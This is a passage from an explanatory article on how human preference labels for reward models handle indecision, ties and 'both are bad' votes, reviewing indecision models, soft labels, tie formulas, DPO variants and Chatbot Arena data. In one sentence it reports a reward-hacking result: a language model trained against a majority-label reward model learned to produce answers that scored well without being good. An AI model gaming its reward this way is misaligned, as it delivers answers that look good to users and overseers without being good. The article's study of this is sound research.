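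High agreement between group averages is even weaker evidence that individual picks reflect real preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human judgements into random halves and compared the overall preferences in each half. Reliability was 0.975 for labelled advertising and 0.966 for unlabelled advertising. Random guesses largely cancel out in averages over many judgements, so reliability can be this high even if many individual picks reflect no preference.

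Developers can also check for bad labels after training. In Wu's label-swapping experiment, statistical tests could distinguish reward models trained on clean labels from those trained with 10% of the labels swapped. But the tests require several trained models or a reference known to be clean, which developers rarely have. The tests also can't identify which labels are wrong.

### The annotator who always picks the longer answer

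These checks could be applied to three hypothetical annotators: one who guesses, one who always picks the longer answer, and one who firmly believes that chatbots shouldn't give political opinions and always picks the answer that declines to.

| Check | Guesses | Picks the longer answer | Rejects political opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair later | Changes half her picks | Never changes | Never changes |
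| Reworded request | Changes half her picks | Never changes | Never changes |
| Answers in the other order | Changes half her picks | Never changes | Never changes |
| Response time | Hard to interpret | Short, like a strong preference | Short, like a strong preference |
| Comparison with others | Disagrees often | Agrees if others share the habit | Disagrees if most people want opinions |

The annotator who chooses by length passes every consistency check, and a filter for disagreement may keep her picks while removing those of the annotator with a real conviction. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient. They recommend interviewing annotators and comparing groups statistically to find people who consistently apply a different standard from the intended one. To check for length, a developer could also pad the losing answer and see whether the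 annotator switches to it. But this kind of test finds only the habits that somebody has thought of, and some people who switch may really want longer answers.

There is some evidence that disagreement reflects people's values and experience. In PluriHarms, people who had seen more toxic behaviour online or used social media more gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators gave lower ones. These traits and a few psychological factors explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with their interactions. Still, a filter that drops contested pairs removes these differences along with the guesses. The reward model then has to generalize from uncontested pairs to the topics on which people disagree.

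These checks also cannot reveal that an annotator would have rejected both answers. Someone who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra may quickly and consistently pick "Sydney" over "Melbourne", in either order, because she thinks it is the more forgivable mistake. To find such pairs, a developer needs a separate judgement of each answer. The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference rated each response for helpfulness and correctness on a five-point scale before they stated a preference. With data like this, a developer can easily find pairs in which both responses got the lowest rating, even if the annotators strongly preferred one of them.

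## Can forced labels be corrected after collection?

A developer who can't tell which labels carry no preference can also keep them all and model how undecided annotators choose. The simplest correction assumes they guess at random and subtracts the guesses. Suppose 78% of annotators picked answer A, and the developer knows that 30% of all annotators guessed. About half of the guesses, or 15 points, would have gone to A, so A's support among people with a real preference is (78 − 15) / 70, or 90%. But she can't tell from the forced picks alone how many people were undecided, or whether they chose at random.

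### Five reasons for indecision

McElfresh and colleagues turned several explanations of indecision into formulas that cover both free and forced choices. Each model assigns a score to picking A, picking B and indecision, and the three-option logit formula converts these scores into the probability of each response. In the table, a and b are the values a person places on the two options, and t is that person's threshold. Swapping a and b in the score for picking A gives the score for picking B.

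| Reason for indecision | Score for picking A | Score for indecision |
|---|---|---|
| The options are too similar | a − b | t |
| The options are too different | a − b | 2 × (size of the gap between a and b) − t |
| Both are bad | a | t |
| Both are good | a | 2 × (the lower of a and b) − t |
| Their merits conflict | A's smallest advantage over B on any feature | t |

If A and B are equal and t is 1, the first model gives scores of 0 to choosing A, 0 to choosing B and 1 to being indecisive, so the person is indecisive 58% of the time. If A is worth three points more than B, this falls to 12%. In the second model, people become more indecisive as the gap grows. McElfresh and colleagues call this model counter-intuitive and include it for completeness. Rho and Lee use the third model for rejection, with t as the acceptance threshold.

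The last model can account for indecision when one patient is younger but drinks more than the other. Each patient is worse on one feature, so each one's smallest advantage is negative, and the model predicts indecision unless the threshold is very low.

The printed formula for two good options doesn't quite match its description, that people are indecisive when both options are above the threshold. With values of 5 and 3 and a threshold of 2, indecision scores 2 × 3 − 2 = 4, while picking the better option scores 5. Under this formula, indecision is the most likely response only if the options are both good and fairly close in value.

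### From indecision to a forced pick

A person who has to choose goes through two stages in this account. She first draws a response from the three above, and if it is A or B, she gives it. If it is indecision, she draws again until she gets A or B with probability q, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that she picks A is then

P(A) + P(indecision) × [q × P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) + (1 − q) × ½].

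The paper's own formula has q and 1 − q the other way round. Swapping them doesn't affect how well the model fits, because the researchers estimate q from the data, but it would reverse what the estimate means.

Given the option, 84% of people would reject both of the bad answers, which score −2 and −3. If people must choose, and draw again whenever they would have rejected both, 73% pick the first answer, exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If they guess instead of drawing again, 54% pick it. For two good answers that score 2 and 1, the figures are 73% and 71%. Drawing again therefore hides the indecision completely, while guessing only makes the gap between the answers look smaller.

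The account leaves out the shared habits that do the most damage to a reward model. It assumes that, among people with the same values, undecided people's picks split evenly, split as decided people's picks do, or fall somewhere in between. In the kidney study, undecided people's picks seem to have fallen outside this range on at least two of the 15 questions. The numbers are small and people's values differ, so this doesn't refute the account. But we would expect this result if people have rules they use only when they can't decide, such as favouring the patient who drinks less.

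### Can forced answers reveal the reason?

McElfresh and colleagues tested the models on a larger survey with two groups of 132 people. Each person compared 40 randomly generated pairs of kidney patients. One group could flip a coin instead of choosing, and the other had to choose. The researchers left out 26 people who could flip the coin but never did.

They fitted every model to 20 of each person's answers and tested it on the other 20. For comparison, they also fitted a random model, a small neural network and the standard logit, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry formula. The test score is the average log probability a model gave to the person's actual answers. Always predicting 50% on a forced choice scores −0.69, and a perfect model would score 0.

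| Model | Fits best, free group (106 people) | Fits best, forced group (132 people) | Median test score, forced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too similar | 29 | 26 | −0.47 |
| Too different | 11 | 31 | −0.47 |
| Both bad | 8 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Both good | 22 | 1 | −0.55 |
| Conflict | 0 | 2 | −0.58 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 | −0.55 |
| Random | 1 | 6 | −0.69 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 | −0.49 |

On forced answers alone, the two models based on differences predicted people's choices better than the standard logit, with a log-likelihood of −0.47 per answer against −0.55. They typically gave about 63% probability to the answer the person chose, while the logit gave about 58%. McElfresh and colleagues take this as a sign that the indecision models describe people's decisions more accurately, even when people can't express indecision.

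A simpler possible explanation is that some of the gain over the logit comes from the scale of the scores. The two winning models assume opposite theories of indecision, yet they perform equally well. In both, the score for picking A is a − b and the score for picking B is b − a, so the two scores differ by twice the difference in value. The researchers only tried weights between −1 and 1 for each of the patients' features. Within those limits, doubling the difference allows firmer predictions than the logit can make. Fitting a logit with a wider range of weights would show how much of the gain comes from scale.

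The low-desirability model, the closest to a "both are bad" vote, fitted best for only one of the 132 people who had to choose. This tells us little about how common such judgements are, because kidney patients aren't bad options in the way that wrong answers are. The model also becomes identical to the standard logit if undecided people draw again, so it could hardly have fitted much better. In the free group, where people could express indecision, it fitted best for eight people and second best for another 32.

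The gain was smaller when one model learned from many people's picks at once, as reward models usually do. The researchers fitted one model to answers from 100 people who had to choose, then tested it on those people's other answers and on answers from new people. The logit scored −0.56, and the two difference models scored −0.53 and −0.52.

### Ratings that a person would also accept

The indecision models require a theory of why people hesitate. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* by asking which answers a person would find reasonable. They use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a person would find more than one answer reasonable. They study language models that judge other models' outputs. Developers check these judges against human ratings, and the same problem arises when they check a reward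 model against forced picks.

Suppose 100 people must say whether a comment is toxic. Some find only "yes" reasonable, some only "no", and some would accept either. Let θ be the list of these three shares, and O the shares of "yes" and "no" that we observe. The matrix F contains the chance of each forced answer for each kind of person. Then

O = Fθ.

People who accept only one answer give that answer, so the only unknown in F is what the others do. If half of them say "yes", two very different comments can have the same result:

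| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 30 | 45 |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 30 | 45 |
| Both are reasonable | 40 | 10 |
| Say "yes" when forced | 50 | 50 |

For the first comment, the calculation is 30 + ½ × 40 = 50. A third comment could have shares of 20, 40 and 40, with three-quarters of the undecided people saying "yes", and would also get 50. The forced ratings contain one independent number, while θ contains two and F adds another. No amount of forced ratings can determine all three. (The full model also has a second matrix for mistakes and lapses of attention.)

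Even knowing F wouldn't be enough, since F is the same for the first two comments. It helps to know what share of the people who said "no" would also have accepted "yes", which the researchers call β. It is 20 out of 50 for the first comment and 5 out of 50 for the second. The share of people who accept "yes" is the forced "yes" share plus β times the forced "no" share, which gives 70% and 55%.

A developer can estimate β by asking some people for both kinds of rating. But β depends on how many people were undecided about each comment. If the developer applied the average of 25% to both comments, she would get 62.5% for each, which is right on average but loses the difference between them.

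An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes the experiments, which covered 11 rating tasks on properties such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. The researchers asked commercial language models for both forced ratings and sets of reasonable ratings, ten times per item. The models differed widely in how they resolved indecision. On one fluency task, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53.

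A model judge can accept the same ratings as people and still appear to disagree with them when each must pick one. If people usually say "yes" when they find both answers acceptable, and the model usually says "no", a comparison of forced ratings counts those differences as disagreements. A worse judge may look better because its forced answers happen to match people's.

In the final version, with nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge chosen using forced ratings performed up to 31% worse on practical tasks, such as filtering content, than the judge chosen using sets of reasonable ratings. Suppose 40% of people call a comment toxic when they must choose, and 30% of the rest would also accept "toxic" (β = 0.3). Then 58% would accept "toxic" in total, so a filter with a 50% cut-off should suppress the comment, but it would not do so if it relied on the forced ratings.

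The 31% is the worst case, and using forced ratings sometimes led to the right judge. The human side of the experiment was also partly simulated, because the datasets contained only forced human ratings. Guerdan and colleagues therefore tried different human values of β within the range they had measured for the models. Selecting judges with F estimated from just 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as selecting them with F fully known. But this test assumed that β was the same for every item in a task, and the kidney questions suggest that people may resolve their indecision differently from one item to the next.

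The two-label example also leaves out people who find neither option reasonable. For a pair of chatbot answers, the method could recover "neither" votes only if it treated "both are reasonable" and "neither is reasonable" as separate sets.

### Shares of votes instead of winners

Soft labels are easier to use because they need no theory of indecision. If four of five annotators pick answer A, the usual majority label records only that A won. A soft label records 80%, and the loss becomes

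loss = −0.8 × log σ(a − b) − 0.2 × log σ(b − a).

When four of five annotators pick A, the soft-label loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% chance of picking A. With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The soft-label loss equals the average loss from training on all five votes separately, so it restores information that the majority vote discards, but it doesn't correct the votes. If two of the five annotators guessed, their guesses still affect the 80% figure.

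In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley–Terry reward models on both kinds of label and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

| Training data and benchmark | Accuracy, shares | Accuracy, majority | Brier score, shares | Brier score, majority |
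|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels gave better probabilities and higher accuracy in three of the four comparisons, but in the fourth, accuracy fell by more than it rose in any of the others. On PPE-P, three of the four Brier scores are worse than the score from always predicting 50%. The clearest benefit came in reinforcement learning, where the reward model trained on majority labels soon led the language model to produce answers that scored well without being good, while the one trained on soft labels was more stable.

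A soft label can represent disagreement only as a smaller gap between the two answers' rewards. Fang and colleagues tried to separate quality from disagreement by giving each answer an average value and a spread. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling all the averages and all the spreads leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

Their solution adds two rough labels for each answer, one for whether it is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84% of people would put an answer above the low threshold and 50% would put it above the high one, the only bell curve that fits has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The labels also set the zero point of the scale, which comparisons alone don't determine.

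With rough labels from a DeepSeek model, accuracy after training on MultiPref rose to 80.4% on RewardBench but was 58.2% on PPE-P, slightly below the 59.3% for soft labels alone. Training with half of the rough labels worked nearly as well as training with all of them. Because the rough labels came from other AI models rather than people, part of the improvement may reflect those models' existing ability to judge answers.

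Direct preference optimization (DPO) can also use soft labels, but developers have to decide how to treat an even split. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two methods. The older one, conservative DPO, uses the loss above, so a 50:50 split pulls the odds between the two answers back to where they were in the starting model. The newer one multiplies the gap inside the loss by 2p − 1, where p is the share for the preferred answer. This factor is 0.9 when p is 95%, 0.1 when p is 55% and zero for an even split, which therefore has no effect on training.

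Conservative DPO makes sense if the split means that people value the answers equally, and ignoring the pair is safer if they were guessing. The newer method did consistently better on standard benchmarks, particularly when most shares were only moderately one-sided. But the researchers simulated the shares with a language model, so the result doesn't show whether splits among people more often reflect equal value or guessing.

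### When there is only one vote per pair

Most preference datasets have a single vote per pair and therefore no shares. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a Llama model for ten judgements of every pair and used them to set a margin:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − margin).

The margin is 1 if all ten judgements agree, 0.6 if they split eight to two, and 0 if they split evenly. Reward models therefore learn a larger gap between two answers' scores when the judgements mostly agree. To test this, three people estimated, for 150 pairs, how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. On prompts with several correct answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On 50 pairs from datasets not used in training, it rose from 0.377 to 0.488. The correlation fell on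 two of the six datasets, but each had only 25 pairs.

The method has two weaknesses when picks are forced. A pair with a margin of 0 has the ordinary loss, so an arbitrary pick still pushes the scores apart as much as it would without the method. The formula also ignores which answer the ten judgements favoured. If all ten preferred the answer that the human rejected, the margin is 1 and training pushes even harder towards the human's pick, even though the disagreement might be a sign of a careless or arbitrary label.

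Work on text classification also suggests that soft labels have drawbacks. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, found that models trained on soft labels matched annotators better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. These models also marked more comments as contested than the annotators did.

### What to collect

Soft labels require several votes per pair, and even with those votes, researchers can lose evidence of indecision. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) excludes ties before calculating each answer's share of the votes, so five votes for A, one for B and four ties become an 83% share for A.

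A developer could estimate how many annotators were undecided by collecting new judgments on a random sample of the existing pairs, with a "neither" option. These judgments should probably come from the same pool of annotators, because a correction estimated from other people or other prompts may not apply. If different annotators from that pool judge the sample, comparing their answers with the original votes shows how undecided people tend to choose overall when forced. If the same people answer both with and without the "neither" option, the developer can also see which forced picks came from indecision, though someone who has just picked A may be reluctant to reject it soon afterwards.

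The sample can be small if one correction fits every pair. With 100 paired ratings, of which 50 are forced "no" answers, an estimate of 30% for β would have a margin of error of about 13 points. But undecided annotators may choose by length when both answers are bad and guess when both are good. The developer would then need a sample of that size for each situation. Annotators in the sample also need separate buttons for ties and for rejecting both answers. With a single "can't choose" button, the developer would learn how many picks were reluctant, but not whether the reward model should move the two scores closer together or lower both.

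## Does it help to let annotators declare a tie?

A tie button lets annotators answer accurately when two responses are about equally good. Developers who collect ties also need a formula that predicts them, because the Bradley–Terry model allows only a win or a loss. Statisticians published two such formulas around 1970, and researchers have since used both to train language models.

### Two formulas for ties

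In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper started from the limits of perception. They assumed that a judge declares a tie if the difference she perceives between two items is smaller than a threshold, t. If answers A and B have scores a and b, then

P(A wins) = σ(a − b − t),

P(B wins) = σ(b − a − t),

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins).

Roger Davidson took a different route in 1970. He wanted the odds between the two answers to stay the same whether or not judges could declare a tie, which is the independence of irrelevant alternatives again. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This gives

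P(A wins) = exp(a) / S,

P(B wins) = exp(b) / S,

P(tie) = 2k × exp((a + b)/2) / S,

where S is the sum of the three numerators and k controls how common ties are. With t or k at zero, both models reduce to Bradley–Terry.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets t to log 3 and k to 1, so that two equally good answers tie half the time. The models then predict the following.

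| Score gap | Rao–Kupper: A wins, tie, B wins | Davidson: A wins, tie, B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 1 | 47.5%, 41.5%, 10.9% | 38.7%, 47.0%, 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0%, 11.4%, 1.6% | 66.8%, 29.8%, 3.3% |

Deleting the ties does no harm under Davidson's model but inflates the learned gap under Rao–Kupper's. At a true gap of 1, Davidson's model has A winning 2.7 votes for each one B wins, the same ratio as in Bradley–Terry. Under Rao–Kupper's model the ratio is 4.4 to 1, so a reward model trained only on the decided votes would learn a gap of 1.47. The ratio is higher because annotators in that model name a winner only when they perceive a large difference, and they mostly perceive it in A's favour.

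The kidney study offers a rough check if we treat its coin flips as ties. The group with the coin chose the majority patient in 62.5% of its answers and the minority patient in 8.0%. Fitting Rao–Kupper to those figures and setting the threshold to zero predicts that 81.4% of forced picks would go to the majority patient. Davidson's model predicts 88.7%. The actual figure was 83.4%, which is closer to Rao–Kupper's prediction. This is only one comparison, and it pools 15 different questions, but it favours the idea that undecided people often have a slight preference and follow it when they must choose.

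### What if undecided people guess?

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculated a reward model's error when people's judgements follow the Rao–Kupper model but annotators can't declare a tie. They assume that annotators who would have declared a tie pick either answer with equal probability. When A's true reward is 1 higher than B's, 47.5% of judgements favour A and 41.5% would be ties, so A gets 68.3% of the picks. From that share, the Bradley–Terry model estimates a gap of only 0.77.

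Their general formula, with θ = exp(t), is

learned gap = true gap + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²) × exp(−true gap)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ × exp(−true gap))].

The added term always pulls the gap towards zero but never reverses the order of the two answers. It can never exceed log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 for the settings above. Very small gaps lose a quarter of their size, and a gap of 3 loses 15%. Small gaps shrink more in proportion here because annotators guess mostly on close pairs, whereas large gaps shrink more in proportion when the same share of annotators guess on every pair.

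The result depends heavily on the coin-flip assumption. If people who would have declared a tie instead pick the answer they slightly prefer, Rao and Kupper's account implies that forced picks fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so there is no bias to correct. If they all choose by length, the bias can be much larger than the formula allows and can reverse the order of the answers.

Liu and colleagues motivate their work with pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data that reward models score almost equally. In one pair, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program. Annotators would probably not have a firm preference between them.

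They first tested the idea on artificial rewards. They generated labels from Rao–Kupper and trained the same network with and without a tie outcome, breaking ties at random for the version without one. The network with ties estimated the gaps more accurately, by 0.02 to 0.04 points on average. This was almost guaranteed, since that network was based on the same model that had produced the data.

For existing datasets without ties, they proposed correcting the bias during training. A 160-million-parameter language model trained with ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) ranked 53.3% of test pairs correctly, and the best corrected version ranked 60.4%. All four accuracies they report are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of about 240 pairs. With so few pairs, the seven-point difference could be chance. With a larger model, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's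 answers in 55.8% and 53.7% of comparisons, excluding ties.

The published correction also seems to have the wrong sign. The algorithm subtracts the bias from the model's current gap before calculating the loss. Because the bias is negative when the gap is positive, subtracting it enlarges the gap used in the loss, so the model can fit the same picks by learning a smaller gap. In the example, the model would settle at 0.58, further from the true value of 1 than the uncorrected 0.77. Recovering the true gap would require adding the bias instead. If the accuracy gain is real, it probably has another cause, such as the smaller gaps keeping the model closer to its starting point.

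In their last experiment, Liu and colleagues used two language models, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to look for ties, meaning pairs with two equally good answers, among the more than 160,000 Anthropic pairs. Llama labeled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labeled 3,553. They then trained models on mixtures of tied and untied pairs. The version of DPO with a tie outcome did better relative to ordinary DPO as the share of ties rose, and it clearly won when every pair was a tie.

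The way DPO begins explains that last win. The model is at first an exact copy of the starting model, so every score gap is zero. The loss for a tie is already at its lowest there, so training on ties alone should leave the model unchanged. The comparison was therefore effectively between ordinary DPO and no training at all. The result suggests that learning from forced picks on tied pairs made the model worse, but not that the other model learned anything from the ties.

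### Adding tied pairs to DPO

Chen and colleagues built DPO versions of both tie models and tested them on translation and summarization. Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, even a tied one. The new versions push the two answers' scores apart when one answer is clearly preferred and pull them together when the pair is tied.

For translation, a language model produced 32 versions of each sentence, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored them against a human translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties. For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers trained a model with DPO and then used its scores to find the closest pair for each post. About 15% of the pairs became ties. Another model, PairRM, compared the finished summaries with 256 written by people.

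The table shows each method's best result and how far the model had drifted from its starting point, measured as KL divergence. When several settings gave the same result, it shows the one with the least drift. It leaves out one translation run that got a high score by producing text three times too long.

| Training | Chinese–English score | Drift | Summaries preferred to human ones | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
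| Before training | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| Rao–Kupper version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson version, clear and tied pairs | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO slightly lowered its best results. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions mostly avoided this loss and often reached a given quality with less drift, which leaves less room to exploit mistakes in the scores. With β at 0.3, the summaries won 63.7% of comparisons after ordinary DPO on clear pairs and 58.6% after ordinary DPO on clear and tied pairs. They won 68.0% with the Rao–Kupper version and 68.8% with the Davidson version.

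When Chen and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in every tied summary pair, ordinary DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 60.9%, a difference of six summaries, so the labels on these pairs seem to have carried almost no useful information. Evenly split labels also pull the model back towards its starting point, as in conservative DPO.

However, discarding ties can leave a model with strong preferences between answers of nearly equal quality. On new Chinese translations, a model trained only on clear pairs strongly favoured one of two translations that BLEURT scored almost equally. Its score gaps on such pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 with β at 0.1, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper model. Developers who train only on clear pairs, as the makers of Llama 3 did, may see the same effect.

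These results are less decisive than they look in the table. At a drift of about ten, the Davidson version beat clear-pair DPO by 67.2% to 63.7%, a difference of nine summaries out of 256. Every result for the new versions comes from training on clear and tied pairs together, so we can't tell how much the ties contributed. The Rao–Kupper loss also pushes clear pairs apart harder than ordinary DPO does, with a strength of 0.75 instead of 0.5 at a gap of zero, and this alone could change the outcome.

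The French–English results were more mixed. All the methods scored within 0.2 points of one another on BLEURT. On BLEU, a metric based on matching words, ordinary DPO on clear pairs scored 38.9, compared with 37.8 for the best Davidson run and 36.1 for the best Rao–Kupper run. The Rao–Kupper version's translations were between 5% and 60% longer than the human ones, depending on the setting.

Neither Liu's team nor Chen's trained on ties that people had declared. Both name this as a limitation and say such data were scarce. By then, visitors to Chatbot Arena had declared hundreds of thousands of ties, but these were votes on a public website rather than a dataset collected for training. The pairs of translations with nearly equal automatic scores may not be the pairs a reader would call ties.

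### Do ties mean that two models are equally good?

The Arena votes do show how well the old formulas describe people's ties. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues fitted 30 models to 1,374,996 comparisons between 129 chatbots. Ties made up 20.4% of the comparisons, which is too low a share for them to include the "both are bad" votes.

Here each chatbot has one score, and the standard Rao–Kupper and Davidson models use a single parameter for all ties. This fitted badly. Ameli and colleagues then allowed the tie threshold to vary between pairs, by adding a contribution from each of the two chatbots. With 20 such factors, the typical error in Rao–Kupper's predicted number of ties per pair fell about sixfold, from 103.5 to 16.8. (The paper's claim of an improvement by "two orders of magnitude" fits the total number of ties for each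 chatbot better.)

Some of that improvement was overfitting. When the researchers held back a tenth of the votes for testing, ten factors cut the error on ties by about half, but with 20 factors almost all of that gain disappeared. The result with ten factors still shows that the gap in strength is not enough to predict how often two chatbots tie, so something else about the chatbots, or about the questions people ask them, must matter.

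The choice of model hardly affected the rankings, since any two of the 30 models put at least 98% of chatbot pairs in the same order. Someone who only wants a leaderboard can therefore treat ties in almost any reasonable way, but a reward model also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, proposed that ties depend more on the question than on the chatbots. For example, a strong model and a weak one will both say Paris when asked for the capital of France. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 Arena queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. On the most subjective queries, visitors were more likely to name a winner.

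Across 106,000 comparisons, draws were nearly as common between chatbots with different ratings as between those with similar ratings. Only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest rating differences did the frequency of draws fall, by 4% to 11%. Tang and colleagues conclude that a draw isn't good evidence of equal ability.

This may be less of a problem for the tie models than it appears. A difference of 100 Elo points corresponds to a score gap of 0.58. With t set to log 3, Rao–Kupper predicts only 6% fewer ties at that gap than between equally rated chatbots, and Davidson predicts 2% fewer. If most of the chatbots were that close, we would expect a nearly flat tie rate even if the formulas were right.

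Tang and colleagues also tested whether ratings improve when draws are ignored. They went through the votes in three Arena datasets, covering text, search and images, in chronological order. They predicted each result from the current ratings, then updated the ratings. Rating systems normally move the two ratings closer together after a draw. The researchers compared this with skipping the update after every draw, while still counting draws among the results to predict.

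| Rating system | Average relative change in accuracy when draws are skipped |
|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, updated after each vote | +1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% |

Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come simply from using fewer votes. But the gains were small in absolute terms. Elo's accuracy on the search data, for example, rose from 43.9% to 45.0%.

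The test shows that the usual update handles draws badly, but draws may still contain information. Counting a tie as half a win for each side shrinks the gap too much under both tie models. In the earlier example, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.77 under Rao–Kupper and 0.5 under Davidson. Skipping the ties removes that error. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with a built-in threshold for draws, gained the least from skipping them, which fits this explanation.

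The finding about easy questions is less worrying for reward modelling than for leaderboards. A leaderboard ranks chatbots by their general quality, and a tie on a question about the capital of France is little evidence of which is better. A reward model scores individual answers to a given question, so if both answers are "Paris", they should get equal scores and a tie is the correct label.

### AI judges rarely declare ties

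Developers who replace annotators with language models may get few ties even if they allow them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 judge 5,103 single-turn comparisons from Search Arena, where chatbots answer using web searches. Visitors had called 20.5% of the comparisons ties and said in another 11.4% that both answers were bad. GPT-4.1 declared a tie in 4.25%.

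The researchers compared this judge with a method based on "nuggets", or single facts. GPT-4.1 listed the facts that a good answer should contain and checked which of them each answer supported. If the two answers' scores differed by no more than 0.07, the pair counted as a tie.

| | GPT-4.1 as judge | Nugget method |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the visitor | 2,298 | 1,862 |
| Opposite winner | 1,102 | 817 |
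| Tie, though the visitor named a winner (calculated) | about 75 | about 796 |

GPT-4.1 almost always named a winner, so it both reversed and agreed with more human preferences than the nugget method did. When GPT-4.1 named a winner, the visitor agreed in 68% of cases, compared with 70% for the nugget method. GPT-4.1 was therefore about as accurate, and differed mainly in naming a winner on close pairs too. The totals imply that it named a winner in about 91% of the cases where the visitor had named none.

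The instructions probably explain part of this. GPT-4.1 had to declare a tie if both responses cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. That definition doesn't cover two different answers that are equally useful or both bad, and GPT-4.1 had no separate verdict for rejecting both. A broader definition might have produced more ties.

Still, when Liu and colleagues asked directly whether two responses were equally good, Llama 3 and Qwen2 labeled even fewer pairs as ties, about 0.5% and 2.2%. Qwen2 found about four times as many ties as Llama 3, so the number of ties in a dataset can depend as much on the judge as on the answers.

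Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open-weight models compare pairs of arguments on debate topics, with the option to declare a tie. The best model matched the human label in 53% of cases, while always giving the most common label would have matched about 47%. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, since only one crowdworker judged each pair.

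In that study, a tie could also mean that the judge was inconsistent. Each model judged every pair three times, and if it answered "A", "B" and "Tie" once each, the researchers recorded a tie. They then counted every tie as one win for each argument. A reward model trained on such labels couldn't distinguish pairs the judge consistently rated equal from pairs on which its verdict changed.

### Equally good or equally bad

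Even a perfectly reliable tie doesn't show how good the answers are. Both tie models use only the difference between two scores, so the scores still have no fixed zero point. The formulas above predict a tie half the time for two correct answers that both score 2 ("Canberra." and "It is Canberra.") and for two wrong answers that both score −3 ("Sydney" and "Melbourne").

On Search Arena, 36% of the votes without a winner rejected both answers. A developer who merges those votes with the ties trains the reward model to give the two answers equal scores, which may be right, but not to give both low scores. Tang and colleagues also merged the two kinds of vote, so their draws include pairs of bad answers as well as pairs of good ones.

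In DPO, a tie between two wrong answers can at least keep the model from learning an arbitrary preference. If a model answers "Sydney" 30% of the time and "Melbourne" 20%, a tie keeps their odds at 3 to 2. But as with a forced pick, the loss doesn't depend on their combined probability. To make both answers less likely, the training data must include a separate "both are bad" vote, and the formula must have an outcome for it. A later version of Rao–Kupper includes such an outcome.

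## Can a reward model learn when no answer is good enough?

A neither vote can lower the scores of both answers if the training formula includes rejection as an outcome. Rho and Lee train a reward model in this way. They use the three-option logit formula, in which rejection has a score of 0 and competes with the two answers. If the answers have scores a and b, then

loss for picking A = log(1 + exp(a) + exp(b)) − a,

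loss for rejecting both = log(1 + exp(a) + exp(b)).

Suppose A's current score is 2 and B's is 1. The model then predicts that 66.5% of annotators will pick A, 24.5% will pick B and 9.0% will reject both. A vote for A has a loss of 0.41. It pushes A's score up with strength 0.335 (1 − 0.665) and B's score down with strength 0.245. A vote for "neither" has a loss of 2.41 and pushes both scores down, A's with strength 0.665 and B's with strength 0.245. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every vote pushes one score up as strongly as it pushes the other down, so no vote pushes both down.

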